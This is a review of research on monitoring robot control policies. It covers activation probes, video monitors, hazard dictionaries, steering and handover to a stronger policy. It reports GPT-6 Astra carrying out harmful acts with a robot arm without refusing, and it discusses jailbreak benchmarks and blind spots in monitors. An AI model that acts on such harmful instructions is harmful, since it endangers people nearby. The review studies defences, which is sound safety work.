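VQ-BeT's motion jumps when it switches from one discrete option to another, and its failures were jerky. Diffusion Policy tended to fail smoothly, by stalling. Frequent reversals accompanied failure in all three policies, probably because a robot that moves back and forth isn't making progress on the task. Speed violations were at best a weak signal of failure, even though Gupta describes speed checks as the most common safety mechanism in VLA deployment code.

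Gupta computed each signal over the whole episode, so these figures don't show that reversals give an early warning. The figures come from 100 episodes for each of the first two policies and 50 for ACT. ACT also performed a different task, as Gupta acknowledges, so its place between the other two policies could reflect the task instead of the policy.

*SAFE* shows a similar contrast between larger policies on the same tasks. STAC scored 0.85 on unseen tasks with π0-FAST, which generates discrete tokens, but only 0.48 with π0, which generates continuous motion. The score of *SAFE*'s LSTM fell less, from 0.84 with π0-FAST to 0.71 with π0. Activations may therefore still help detect a failure when the policy's actions stay smooth and give no warning.

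OpenVLA generates discrete tokens, as π0-FAST does, yet the LSTM scored only 0.72 with it, about the same as with π0, so the distinction between discrete and continuous policies doesn't fully explain the scores. The way each policy fails may matter more. π0-FAST often swung the arm into odd positions, which is easier to detect than freezing or shaking in place, as OpenVLA tended to do.

### Video models as monitors

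Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Robometer, a video model that judges progress without access to the policy, both as released and after fine-tuning on 300 successful and 300 failed episodes. Fine-tuning raised its AUROC over whole simulated episodes from 0.779 to 0.922, slightly above the progress probe's 0.909. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the fine-tuned version caught 34% of failures by the halfway point, compared with 19% for the progress probe.

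These figures use Robometer's estimate of progress. Robometer also estimates the probability of success, but that estimate scored only 0.514 before fine-tuning and 0.505 after. The success estimate was designed mainly for judging the end of an episode, so it is a poor choice for continuous monitoring.

The probe's main advantages over a fine-tuned video model are therefore that it is faster and needs no failed episodes. It may also be more accurate on new tasks. The probe scored 0.900 on simulated tasks left out of its training, while Robometer without fine-tuning scored 0.779. The researchers did not test the fine-tuned Robometer on held-out tasks, so it is unclear how much of its improvement would carry over.

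### Real robots

Bhardwaj and colleagues also recorded 120 episodes on a real Franka arm, with ten successes and ten failures for each of six tasks. They marked the onset of every failure by hand and tested whether each monitor gave higher scores to the steps after it than to normal steps. When the monitors had trained on all six tasks, the AUROC was:

| Monitor | Stack blocks | Knife into bowl | Lift stacked spoon | Move candy bag | Move coffee bag | Pour coffee beans |
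|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| FAIL-Detect, on activations | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| *SAFE*, MLP | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The averages printed in the paper don't match the per-task scores. The printed averages are 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, a novelty detector, but the per-task scores average 0.72 and 0.76, which puts FAIL-Detect ahead. The paper's claim that its probe beats every baseline therefore depends on the printed averages. The researchers may have computed those by pooling the steps of all six tasks, which can give a different result. FAIL-Detect's score also falls from 0.76 to 0.69 on unseen real tasks, whereas the printed averages show no change.

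The progress probe's average is lower because of the coffee-bean task. Without that task, the probe averages 0.81 and FAIL-Detect averages 0.76. The researchers suspect that the spill was too small to affect the activations much, but FAIL-Detect scored 0.74 on the task using the same activations. The progress label therefore seems a likelier cause, though ten failures are too few to establish either explanation.

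On unseen real tasks, the progress probe averaged 0.81, the highest of any monitor tested. With the beans excluded, it averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.80 on unseen ones. Its unseen-task averages are much higher than the 0.64 that *SAFE* achieved on unseen tasks with its own real arm, but the two tests differ in important ways. Recognising a failure that has already happened counts towards the step-by-step score. In two of *SAFE*'s real-arm examples, the alarm also came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

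Tests on "unseen" tasks also differ in whether the policy had been fine-tuned on those tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy on all six real tasks, so the held-out ones were new only to the probe. The same is true of the real-arm tests by Podolinsky and colleagues and of *SAFE*'s tests on LIBERO-10. *SAFE*'s real-arm tests used a policy that had not been fine-tuned for the 13 tasks. These tests are closer to the situation in which a general failure detector would be useful, and the probe did worse in them than in simulation.

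Huang and colleagues ran an even harder test, in which a Unitree G1-D, a two-armed humanoid robot, had to pick up a pear or a milk carton from a table. They trained the monitors and set their thresholds entirely in simulation, on a different robot, then ran them on recordings of 12 real trials for each object. A monitor was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised no alarm in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 of the 24 trials, *SAFE*'s MLP in 5, and STAC-Single, a version of STAC that needs only one plan per call, in 1.

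ActProbe did best, but it was not useful at that threshold. For each object, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been correct in at least 6 of the 12 trials. The paper calls this successful transfer from simulation to a real robot, which seems too generous. The scores may still have ranked the trials reasonably well, since a threshold set in simulation can easily be wrong for a real robot. The obvious next test would be to calibrate the threshold on real episodes.

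All five studies tested robots on manipulation tasks, including the humanoid, which worked at a table. *SAFE* notes that it is unclear how well its detectors would transfer to other robot bodies. Developers of cars, drones or walking robots would need their own tests, because these machines use different sensors and can fail much faster than an arm handling objects.

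## Detecting danger to people and property

A monitor that caught every failed attempt could still miss most of the dangerous ones. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) ran π0.5 on 200 simulated LIBERO-10 episodes. An episode was unsafe if the robot moved a bystander object by more than 5 mm, pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, hit itself, or tilted an object it was carrying by more than 30°. The robot completed its task in 88.0% of episodes and stayed safe in 70.5%, but did both in only 62.0%. These figures imply that 52 of the 59 unsafe episodes ended in success, so a perfect failure detector would have flagged only the other seven.

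### Dangerous situations and dangerous actions

Bolla also tested whether small trained models, called critics, could predict these violations half a second ahead. Five critics received the planned actions together with object positions, images or the policy's own features. A sixth received only the state of the scene. The five had AUROCs between 0.778 and 0.864, good enough to be useful, but the sixth also reached 0.864 without the planned actions.

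The five critics had learned to recognise dangerous situations, such as a gripper close to a bystander object, but not dangerous actions. When the policy proposed 16 plans from the same state, the critics barely separated the safe plans from the unsafe ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Such a monitor would tend to raise the same alarm for a careful movement past a glass as for a careless one.

The training data may be part of the problem. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe plans, so the critics saw few cases in which the choice of action mattered. *CoFreeVLA* (2026) describes a way to get more such cases. Its estimator predicts whether a robot's two arms will collide, using a visual feature from the VLA, the state of both arms and the planned actions. A geometric checker labels many slightly altered plans, and the training set includes extra copies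 of the near-collisions. This works because software can calculate collisions, but no formula can label a plan to put bleach in a cup as unsafe.

### A dictionary of harmful concepts

In *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) search the activations for signs that a task involves something hazardous, such as gasoline or a knife. Their method, SAFE-Dict (unrelated to *SAFE*), needs no recordings of accidents.

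First, a vision-language model lists the objects in the images and instructions of a robot dataset. For each object, or concept, a language model writes 300 sentences in the style of robot instructions and assigns a harmfulness weight w between 0 and 1. The software runs each sentence through the policy with an image and records the activation at the last decoder layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which each concept's activations vary most. These directions form the columns of the dictionary matrix D.

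While the robot works, the software approximates the current activation h as a weighted sum of the directions. It chooses the coefficients z that minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + α Σ|zᵢ| + β Σzᵢ²

The first term measures how badly the sum fits h. The α term pushes most coefficients to zero, so that only a few concepts explain the activation, and the β term keeps the solution stable when directions are similar. The harm score is

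s = Σ wᵢzᵢ

If s exceeds 0.85, the software reduces the coefficients of the harmful concepts by 60%, computes a new activation h′ = Dz′ from the reduced coefficients, and lets the robot continue with h′.

Suppose the robot has to put a gasoline can on a stove, and the coefficients are 0.7 for gasoline, 0.5 for the stove and 0.4 for the table. With weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, the score is 0.63 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.90, which is above the threshold. Reducing the first two coefficients to 0.28 and 0.20 lowers the score to 0.37. Neither gasoline nor the stove alone would have raised the score above the threshold, so the score can detect some dangerous combinations.

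But the method has trouble distinguishing between the robot's actions on those objects. The instructions for listing concepts exclude verbs, so taking the gasoline off the stove involves the same dictionary entries as putting it there. Unless the verb happens to change the coefficients, the method will interfere as much when the robot is removing the hazard as when it is creating it.

It is also unclear whether each direction represents its concept. All 300 gasoline sentences mention gasoline, while the room and the action vary. Standard PCA first subtracts the average activation, which would remove much of what the sentences share. The derivation in the paper's appendix skips this step, but the resulting direction may mostly reflect what all robot instructions have in common.

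PCA also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. If the gasoline direction were reversed, its coefficient would be −0.7 and would lower the harm score. The algorithm in the appendix avoids this by comparing the absolute value of each harmful coefficient with the threshold separately. This rule differs from the summed score in the main text and would not trigger an intervention with the numbers above.

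### What the 70% cut measures

The paper's abstract claims a cut of over 70% in attack success, the share of episodes in which the system carries out an unsafe behaviour. These are the results behind it:

| Test set | Model | Without SAFE-Dict | With SAFE-Dict | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm | Default model | 84.7% | 7.8% | 91% |
| BadRobot | Llama-3.2-Vision | 73.8% | 6.3% | 91% |
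| BadRobot | Qwen2-VL | 29.5% | 5.4% | 82% |
| RoboPAIR | LLaVA | 50.3% | 19.5% | 61% |

The claim is true for three of the four rows if it means a relative reduction. BadRobot and RoboPAIR test whether a model resists attempts to manipulate it into doing harmful tasks. Wen and colleagues ran both tests on general vision-language models, which write their plans as text, so the results are weak evidence about a policy that produces motor commands.

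Libero-Harm is closer to a working robot. It rewords the instructions of LIBERO tasks so that a mug becomes a poisoned mug or a can becomes a can full of gasoline. The simulated objects don't change, so the test doesn't show whether SAFE-Dict would detect a hazard the instruction doesn't mention, such as an unlabelled cup of bleach. A text filter on the instruction might do as well as SAFE-Dict, but the only other defence tested was a safety prompt, which reduced attack success to 41.2%.

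Attack success also falls if the intervention makes the policy worse at tasks in general. This may have happened here, because h′ = Dz′ discards everything in the activation that the dictionary cannot represent, which may include the position of the mug. The appendix includes an option to add this remainder back. The Libero-Harm results don't include a success rate on the harmless versions of the tasks, so they don't show whether the robot could still do them.

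The evidence that SAFE-Dict preserves ordinary skill comes from IS-Bench, a set of household tasks in which risks arise along the way. With SAFE-Dict, a vision-language model's success rate fell from 66.5% to 59.2%, while its safe success rate rose from 27.3% to 72.5%. The paper defines both rates as percentages of all tasks, but safe successes cannot outnumber successes. If the safe success rate is a share of completed tasks, safe completions still rose from about 18% to 43% of all tasks.

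Results will probably be worse on new hazards. Attack success on BadRobot ranged from 6% to 60% depending on α, and the main experiments used the value that scored best on the test sets. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the dictionary covers only hazards that someone anticipated and doesn't address perception failures or unexpected physical contact.

### Recognising harm while acting

Robot training may make harmful instructions harder for probes to detect. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that linear probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the original language and vision-language models. The probes did much worse after robot training, especially when the instruction only implied the harm. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite pattern for failure probes, which worked better on π0.5 than on the vision-language model it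 was built on. A developer who wants to detect both harm and failure may therefore need to probe two networks, for instance by also running the original language model once on each new instruction.

General-purpose language models that control robots can refuse in words, but they rarely do. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a small arm through Inspect Robots, software that repeatedly prompts the model for the next movement. The three tasks were to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter and a knife in a toy basket. The model never refused and attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials. It succeeded in four and gave up in the other 11 because it had trouble handling the objects.

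The model's text mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls, each the first call of a trial, and the harm occurred in two of those three trials. The text mentioned grasping in 95% of calls. It included 44 sentences expressing caution, but 42 of them were about the robot's own movement, such as dragging the blade.

Grover then tested a separate check that would run once, before the robot's first movement. Grover gave the same model the instruction and the camera images, but asked whether it would carry out the instruction. A "no" would stop the robot. On the recorded starting images, the model declined all 15 hazardous instructions, naming the harm and who was at risk each time, and none of the 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be as low as 80% and the false-refusal rate as high as 20%. Grover did not run the check on a moving robot, and it can't catch a hazard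 that appears after the robot starts moving, such as a child reaching into the basket.

These results come from text, not activations. Grover analysed the model's notes, its final messages and summaries of its reasoning, which were available for 49% of the calls. A model can represent a danger internally without writing about it, so a probe might still have detected danger in the 461 calls where the text didn't mention it. Researchers could test this on a model with open weights by training a probe on activations recorded while the model answers the safety question, then applying it while the same model moves the arm. If the probe still detected the harm, the model would be representing the danger and acting anyway.

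How openly harmful an act looks seems to affect refusal too. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six language models four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four models refused to stab a baby doll in most trials. No model refused any of the other instructions, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, more than 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was one of the four that usually refused the stabbing, although it had completed it in 17 of 20 trials in the RoboHarm figures cited by Grover. A model's refusals in one set-up are therefore a poor guide to its refusals in another.

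### Unsafe unless motionless

A probe for danger needs training examples that show danger, and nobody can ethically record robots injuring people. In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated the examples instead. They used an image-editing model to add a hazard to real images of robot arms, then a video model to generate what happens next. The hazards are fire, electricity, overflowing water, falling objects, and threats to a person's hand or body. The dataset has 6,000 hazardous and 6,000 safe clips for training, and 1,200 hazardous clips for testing.

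In the test, a policy plans its actions from the first image and an instruction. The plan counts as safe only if all six motion values stay below 0.01 in absolute value at every planned step. For a 50-step plan, all 300 values must therefore be close to zero. Of the 13 policies tested, ten were unsafe in 100% of cases by this measure, and OpenVLA had the lowest unsafe rate, at 95.67%.

This criterion counts any movement as unsafe, even pulling the gripper away from a hand or moving a knife to a safer place. The 13 policies would probably also have scored near 100% on harmless scenes, since they are built to move. Without a comparison to harmless scenes, the result shows only that hazards don't make these policies stop. OpenVLA's slightly lower rate may not reflect caution, because OpenVLA sometimes freezes when it fails.

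Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned one policy, WoG, to stay still in the hazardous scenes and act normally in the safe ones. Its unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. It still worked on ordinary tasks, though its success rate on one simulated robot fell from 73.7% to 64.1%. WoG had therefore learned to distinguish the test scenes from ordinary ones, but not necessarily by their danger. The hazardous training images had all been edited, while the safe ones were real recordings, so WoG could have learned to stay still when it detected traces of editing.

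A probe trained on the same clips could learn the same shortcut. Editing harmless objects into half of the images would control for this, for example a spoon where the hazardous version has a knife. *Beyond Behaviour* measured activations instead of actions on the 1,200 test videos. It gave every policy the same neutral instruction, "complete the household task", so the activations could not be a response to hazardous words. But each policy received one frame at a time, and a single frame cannot show whether a knife is moving towards a hand or away from it.

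### Where the arm is heading

Collisions are easier to define than harm, and they depend on geometric quantities that activations partly contain. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* trains a small probe on successful episodes to predict the point in space where the policy will grasp. If the instruction names a sponge and the predicted point is 30 cm from it, next to a knife, the monitor can react before the gripper closes. The monitor runs more compute-intensive safety checks only after such a mismatch or another warning, which made the system up to 40% faster in simulation than one that always ran them.

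The precision of such a probe limits what it can prevent. With an error of a few centimetres, it could distinguish objects at opposite ends of a table, but not a cup from the glass touching it. Bolla's results suggest that collision avoidance can require millimetre accuracy. A filter that simulated the policy's plans and chose the safest considerably raised the share of safe episodes. When the object positions it used were typically off by 3 mm, it lost 70% of that gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

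A probe for the grasp target also doesn't detect whether the target is dangerous. If someone asks for the knife and the arm reaches for it, the target matches the request, so the monitor raises no alarm.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, combine the policy's intended target with measured positions. They identify the target from attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token in a transformer draws on the others. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and in π0.5 one head in layer 12 mostly attends to the object the arm is about to approach. The software adds up that head's attention on each object over recent images and divides the total by the object's area, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. It treats the object with the highest score as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object scores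 clearly higher than the rest, it treats them all as obstacles.

A safety filter then adjusts each movement as little as possible while limiting how fast the gripper approaches an obstacle. If h is roughly the gap between them, each step must satisfy

hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)hₜ

With γ = 0.2 and a gap of 10 cm, the gap must be at least 8 cm after one step and 6.4 cm after two. If no movement satisfies this for every obstacle, the robot stops.

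The researchers compared the filter with one that received the obstacle's true position at the start of the episode but never updated it. Averaged over four groups of simulated tasks, these were the shares of episodes with a collision:

| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Attention-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

With moving obstacles, the filter prevented most collisions that the fixed version missed, but the robot still hit something in more than a quarter of episodes. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit things, and errors in locating objects cause other collisions.

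The title overstates how much the system uses the policy's internal knowledge. Attention only identifies the object that the filter should not avoid. The positions of all other objects come from a separate segmentation model and depth measurements, which take far longer to compute than the 0.8 milliseconds needed to read the attention. Exempting the target this way could be dangerous around people. If the filter tracked hands and the policy reached for one, attention would mark the hand as the target and the filter would stop protecting it. Developers should therefore put people on a list of obstacles that the filter always avoids, regardless of attention.

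### Rules outside the policy

An external check can use explicit rules about which combinations of objects and actions are dangerous. *RoboSafe* (2025) treats the robot's controller as a black box and checks its actions with another vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before each action, this model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves similar past cases from a memory and writes a short rule as program code. The software blocks the action if the rule applies, for example if the action is "turn on the microwave" and there is a fork inside.

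RoboSafe also checks the order of events. A rule can require the robot to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on, and if the robot doesn't, the software inserts the missing action into the plan. A probe that reads one activation at a time cannot directly represent such a deadline.

In simulated homes, RoboSafe reduced the share of hazardous instructions that the robot carried out from 84.1% to 4.8%, averaged over three controllers. Success on harmless tasks fell from 96.2% to 89.0%. With ThinkSafe, another safeguard, the robot carried out 7.6% of hazardous instructions but completed only 24.1% of harmless tasks. On longer tasks with timing requirements, RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10.0% to 36.7%, so most plans were still unsafe or incomplete. The test on a physical arm consisted of two cases.

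All of these controllers choose among named actions, such as "pick up the knife". A VLA outputs only numbers for its motors, so a rule about microwaves can't be applied until another model works out what the movement is for. The rules also depend on a correct list of what is in the scene.

*HazardArena* (2026) measures how well a vision-language model judges hazards without written rules. A model with 7 billion parameters stopped 86.7% of unsafe scenarios and wrongly refused 15.0% of safe ones. Given only the instruction, it stopped all the unsafe scenarios but refused 30.4% of the safe ones. Given only the image, it refused everything, so judging danger evidently requires both. In one example, a larger model let the robot throw away valuables because it classified the act as harmless, so a model that detects danger to people may still miss danger to property.

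Probes could supply the facts that a safety rule depends on. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes probes trained on all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA's language model to detect facts such as whether one object is inside another or an appliance is on. If such probes were accurate enough, a robot could apply a rule about forks and microwaves without a second large model. A person could still read, check and correct the rule.

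### What the policy never receives

A probe can detect a hazard only if information about it reaches the policy. The version of π0.5 that Park, Zhang and colleagues used receives the instruction, images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and the robot's own joint or gripper state. For a robot with these inputs, the table lists what a probe could use and what else would be necessary:

| Hazard | Information available to a probe | Additional check or sensor |
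|---|---|---|
| Gasoline can mentioned in the instruction | Words | Rule about how the robot may use it |
| Knife near a visible hand | Images | Measured distance to the hand |
| Glass beside the gripper's path | Images and robot state | Depth camera |
| Fork inside a closed microwave | None, if the policy keeps no history | Record of earlier steps |
| Hot pan that looks cold | None | Temperature sensor |
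| Pressing too hard on an object | At most indirect signs | Force sensor |
| Person behind the robot, out of view | None | Scanner or camera covering that area |

In the last case, more training data, a deeper layer or a larger readout would not improve the probe. If neither camera shows the person and nothing else about the inputs changes, the policy computes the same activations whether or not the person is there, so the probe gives the same score.

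Even when a hazard is in view, a direct measurement may be more reliable than a probe. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested signals for predicting collisions in robots that navigate by following instructions. For the first contact at a new position, signals from the policy's outputs had AUROCs of 0.478 to 0.645, while depth measurements had AUROCs of 0.714 to 0.851. A probe might do better than the output signals because it uses activations, but a depth sensor measures the distance to a wall or a leg whether or not the policy has learned that this distance matters.

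People are a particular problem for probes trained on table-top tasks. When a person steps into view, the images change and the activations probably do too, but a probe trained on episodes without people has not learned what that change means. A novelty detector might still raise an alarm.

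## What happens after an alarm

An alarm has no effect on the robot's motion until the controller responds to it. The mildest response is to slow the arm down, and the most drastic is to cut the power to its motors. In between, the controller can hold the arm still, back it away, change the policy's activations, ask for a new plan, or give control to a stronger policy or a person. Any of these responses can ruin an attempt that was about to succeed, and some can injure a person.

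### Slowing down, holding still and backing away

If the alarm was false, slowing down only delays the task. It also gives the probe more chances to detect a problem, since an arm moving at half speed yields twice as many readings per centimetre if its policy still runs every half-second. But a slow arm can still press a hot pan against someone's skin, and slowing down can interfere with the monitor. The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues would register the slower pace as a further delay, so its alarm would stay on unless developers lengthened the schedule to match.

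Holding the robot still after an alarm gives a person or a second check time to assess the scene, but it doesn't correct the mistake. A policy that always computes the same plan from the same image will repeat the mistake when it resumes if the image hasn't changed.

Backing away at least changes the scene. The gripper has just travelled the path behind it, so that path is probably clear unless someone has reached into it. *ProbeAct*, which decodes object positions from OpenVLA-OFT's activations, starts its recovery by backing away. Its probe reads layer 8, where the software averages 256 image tokens into a 4 × 4 grid to preserve the scene's layout. The researchers trained the probe on 50,000 activations paired with true positions from the simulator.

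The system doesn't predict failures. It detects a failed grasp when the gripper closes completely, or when the gripper rises and the decoded position of the object doesn't. After a first failure, it pushes the gripper back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same area, it places a barrier around the spot:

h = ‖x − c‖² − r²

Here x is the gripper's position, c the point of failure and r the radius of the barrier, so h is positive outside it. For a planned movement u, a filter requires

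2(x − c)·u ≥ −γh

and otherwise adds the smallest correction that satisfies this. Suppose the gripper is 5 cm from c, the radius is 4 cm and γ is 0.5. Then h is 9, and the left side must be at least −4.5. A move of 2 cm straight towards c gives −20, so the filter shortens it to 0.45 cm. Sideways movement remains unchanged. The formula contains nothing that pulls the gripper towards the object, so the policy still has to find a better grasp itself.

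On LIBERO-plus, a version of LIBERO with altered camera angles, lighting and starting positions, ProbeAct raised the success rate from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gain, from 31.9% to 40.3%, came when the robot started in an unusual position. A breakdown of 2,591 tasks lists 151 that ProbeAct rescued, 1,643 that the policy completed with or without it, and 724 that failed both ways. It doesn't account for the other 73, and the only outcome it omits is success without ProbeAct but failure with it. If all 73 tasks ended that way, ProbeAct caused about one failure for every two it prevented.

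These recoveries were measured, but only in simulation, and the experiments don't show how much the probe contributed. A useful comparison would trigger the same push-back when the gripper closes on nothing, without using decoded positions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that the policy often encodes the object's location correctly but moves wrongly. It reports that probes could still decode the link between instruction and object with over 99% accuracy, and places the fault later, in the part of the network that produces actions.

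### Matching the correction to the type of failure

A push-back may help after a missed grasp but not when the robot is about to put a bowl in the wrong place. VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, which is meant to help with choosing a response. The types include failing to grasp an object, putting it in the wrong place, acting on the wrong object, dropping or knocking over an object, and getting stuck.

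Podolinsky and colleagues wrote three simple responses for their simulated tasks. If the probe predicts a wrong destination or a bad placement, the software moves the gripper a short distance towards the correct destination. For a predicted grasp failure, it shifts the gripper sideways, at right angles to its recent motion. For all other predicted failures, the policy replans from where it is.

In one simulated example, the robot was about to drop a bowl into the right compartment of a drainer instead of the left. The alarm paused the policy, the software nudged the gripper left, and the attempt succeeded. In a real example, a similar correction helped the arm grasp a mushroom it would otherwise have missed. For a second real task, turning a basket upright, the appendix describes only what an expert "might" do.

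These examples are illustrations and don't show how often a nudge failed or spoiled a good attempt. The paper's abstract mentions steering "that improves task success", but the researchers give no success rates and state that they did not evaluate the responses. The first response also requires the correct destination's position, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

The probe may also misidentify the type of failure, which would lead to the wrong response. On unseen simulated tasks, its top prediction was right 25.5% of the time, averaged over the types of failure, compared with 14.3% for guessing. On unseen real tasks, its top prediction was barely better than guessing. The correct type was among its top three predictions on those tasks 70.4% of the time, but the researchers had merged rare types until five remained, so three random guesses would include the right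 one 60% of the time.

Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the most dangerous of the three candidates. This is sensible if the response is harmless, such as a pause. But three candidates out of five would often include the most dangerous type, so the robot would frequently use its strongest response for a minor mistake.

### Steering the activations

Software can also make the policy itself produce a different movement by pushing its activations along a chosen direction, as in the tests of whether a policy uses a signal. Häon, Stocking and colleagues introduced a way to do this in VLAs in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They compared activations in the feedforward layers with the vectors the model uses for words, and found directions related to concepts such as speed. Changing the activations along those directions changed the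 robot's behaviour without retraining.

How far to push is a separate problem. A fixed push moves every activation by the same amount, which is too little in some cases and too much in others. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, calculate the smallest push that brings a linear probe's estimate into a permitted range. If the probe estimates s = w·x + b from the averaged activation x, and the upper limit is s_max, the push is

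u = (s_max − s) w / ‖w‖² when s > s_max

A matching formula applies below the lower limit, and the push is zero inside the range. The software adds u to the activation at every token. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the estimate is 10. If the upper limit is 5, the push is −5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (1.4, 0.2), and its estimate is 5.

The push always brings the probe's estimate into range, but the robot may still do the wrong thing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) accordingly defines successful steering by the physical outcome. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured outcomes with π0.5, using 50 attempts per method on a real arm and 100 in simulation. The table gives the share of attempts with the preferred behaviour:

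| Preferred behaviour | Policy alone | Reworded instruction | Method of Häon and colleagues | Smallest push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle (real) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender (real) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |

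This is good evidence that steering can change what a real robot does, including which object it picks up, but weaker evidence about safety. With no forks in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The researchers fitted each probe on attempts at the same task and scored only the choice of object, not whether the robot finished the task. They state that the method doesn't guarantee safety. Steering can also backfire badly. With the wine bottle, the older method made the preferred grasp much rarer than it was without steering.

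The steering also ran throughout each attempt, not in response to an alarm. Steering triggered by an alarm could act too late, because once the gripper has closed on the fork, steering towards the banana can't undo the choice. Steering also forces the probe's reading into the normal range, so the same probe can't confirm that the danger has passed. Developers would need a second probe in a different part of the network, or a check outside the network.

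Some limits don't require steering. When Buurmeijer and colleagues restricted how high the arm could lift an object, clipping its commands worked well. A limit on commands is also easier to inspect than a steering direction in a space of thousands of numbers.

### Asking for another plan

Policies that start each plan from random numbers, such as π0, can produce several plans for the same scene. After an alarm, the software can discard the current plan and choose a better one. If a share q of plans is acceptable and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of K plans is acceptable is

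1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

If each plan has a q = 20% chance of being acceptable, five plans give a 67% chance that at least one is. With q = 0.1%, even 100 plans give only about a 10% chance. Resampling therefore works when the policy produced a bad plan by chance, but not when it consistently gets the task wrong. In the lifting experiment, the arm stayed within its height limits in fewer than 10% of attempts, even after the number of plans was increased from 5 to 100. Drawing 100 plans increased computing time by 583%, compared with about 1% for steering.

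The software also needs a way to tell which plan is better. A probe on the vision-language backbone can't do this in a model like π0.5, because the backbone processes the scene once and the action expert produces all the plans from that result, so every plan gets the same score. A probe on the action expert could give them different scores, but Bolla's critics barely separated safe plans from unsafe ones even though they received the planned actions. Chen cites Pre-VLA, which resamples plans from the same policy and improved success by 6.83 percentage points, so resampling can help when the selection works well enough.

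### AEGIS: handing over to a stronger policy

A new plan from the same policy may repeat the same mistake. AEGIS, the system Chen built around the SmolVLA probe, switches to a different policy after an alarm. SmolVLA controls the arm by default. When the alarm sounds, π0.5, which has about nine times as many parameters, takes over. Neither policy is trained further. Both stay loaded in the same process, so switching doesn't require a network connection.

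The probe scores each step, and a score above the calibrated threshold requests a handover. Three rules then restrict when the handover takes place:

- During a guard period covering the first 20% of the episode, the system ignores all requests.
- A budget cap limits the number of accepted requests to 5% of the episode's steps.
- Control changes only at the next chunk boundary. SmolVLA's chunks have ten actions, so the arm finishes its current short plan first.

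π0.5 then keeps control for at least three chunks, or 30 steps. SmolVLA takes over again only after the probe's score has stayed below a second, lower threshold, which prevents control from switching back and forth when the score is close to the limit.

In an episode of 200 steps, the guard period lasts 40 steps and the cap allows ten handovers. Each handover lasts at least 30 steps, so ten would take at least 300, which is longer than the episode. The cap therefore hardly limits how long the stronger policy runs. The guard period protects good attempts from early false alarms, but it has a more serious drawback for safety, because if the arm swings towards someone's face at step 10, AEGIS does nothing until step 40.

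Chen tested the system on 700 simulated episodes from LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tasks, and reran each episode from the same starting state with different responses. Blind handover used the stronger policy for the same share of steps as probe-triggered handover, and at similar points in the episode, but without using the probe. Random handover triggered at the same rate but at random steps. SmolVLA alone completed 54 of the 700 episodes.

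| Response | Failures rescued (of 646) | Successes broken (of 54) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 65 (10.1%) | 10 | 15.6% |
| Blind handover | 30 (4.6%) | 17 | 9.6% |
| Random handover | 33 (5.1%) | 10 | 11.0% |
| π0.5 throughout | 206 (31.9%) | 8 | 36.0% |

The last row's counts follow from the percentages in the paper. AEGIS rescued about twice as many failures as either control, so the probe's timing mattered. That timing didn't protect successes any better than random timing, since both turned ten successes into failures. Some of that damage may come from π0.5 rather than the switch, because π0.5 failed eight of those 54 episodes even when it ran them from the start.

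The size of the advantage is uncertain because the simulator doesn't produce identical results on different computers. Chen had more than one result for 212 of the episodes. AEGIS led in all 2,000 random selections from these results, but its median lead was 2.5 percentage points over blind handover and 2.7 over random, about half the lead in the main result.

AEGIS had also done much better in a pilot with 56 episodes, rescuing 65.9% of failures. Chen attributes the drop to the pilot's small and easier set of episodes. But in an earlier trial on the same suite, π0.5 had succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 36.0% in the full experiment. Chen doesn't explain that difference, and something else about the set-up may have changed.

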